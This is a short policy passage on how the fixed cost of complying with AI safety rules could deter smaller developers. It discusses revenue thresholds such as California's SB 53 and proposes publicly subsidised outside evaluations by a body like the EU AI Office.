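How much the regime deters newcomers depends on its threshold for coverage. The Code costs the invented developer €60m a year, or 0.15% of its turnover. For a newcomer with €500m of turnover, the same bill would be 12%, which could easily stop it from competing. Exempting small companies would remove that barrier, but a small company can still train a dangerous model. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by tying only its heaviest duties to revenue.

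When a small developer has a leading model, it would be safer to keep the duty to undergo an outside evaluation and subsidise the cost. If a public body did the evaluation free of charge, the developer would face the same test as its larger rivals. In Europe, the AI Office's safety unit would do this work, but it could evaluate only one or two companies a year until it grows.
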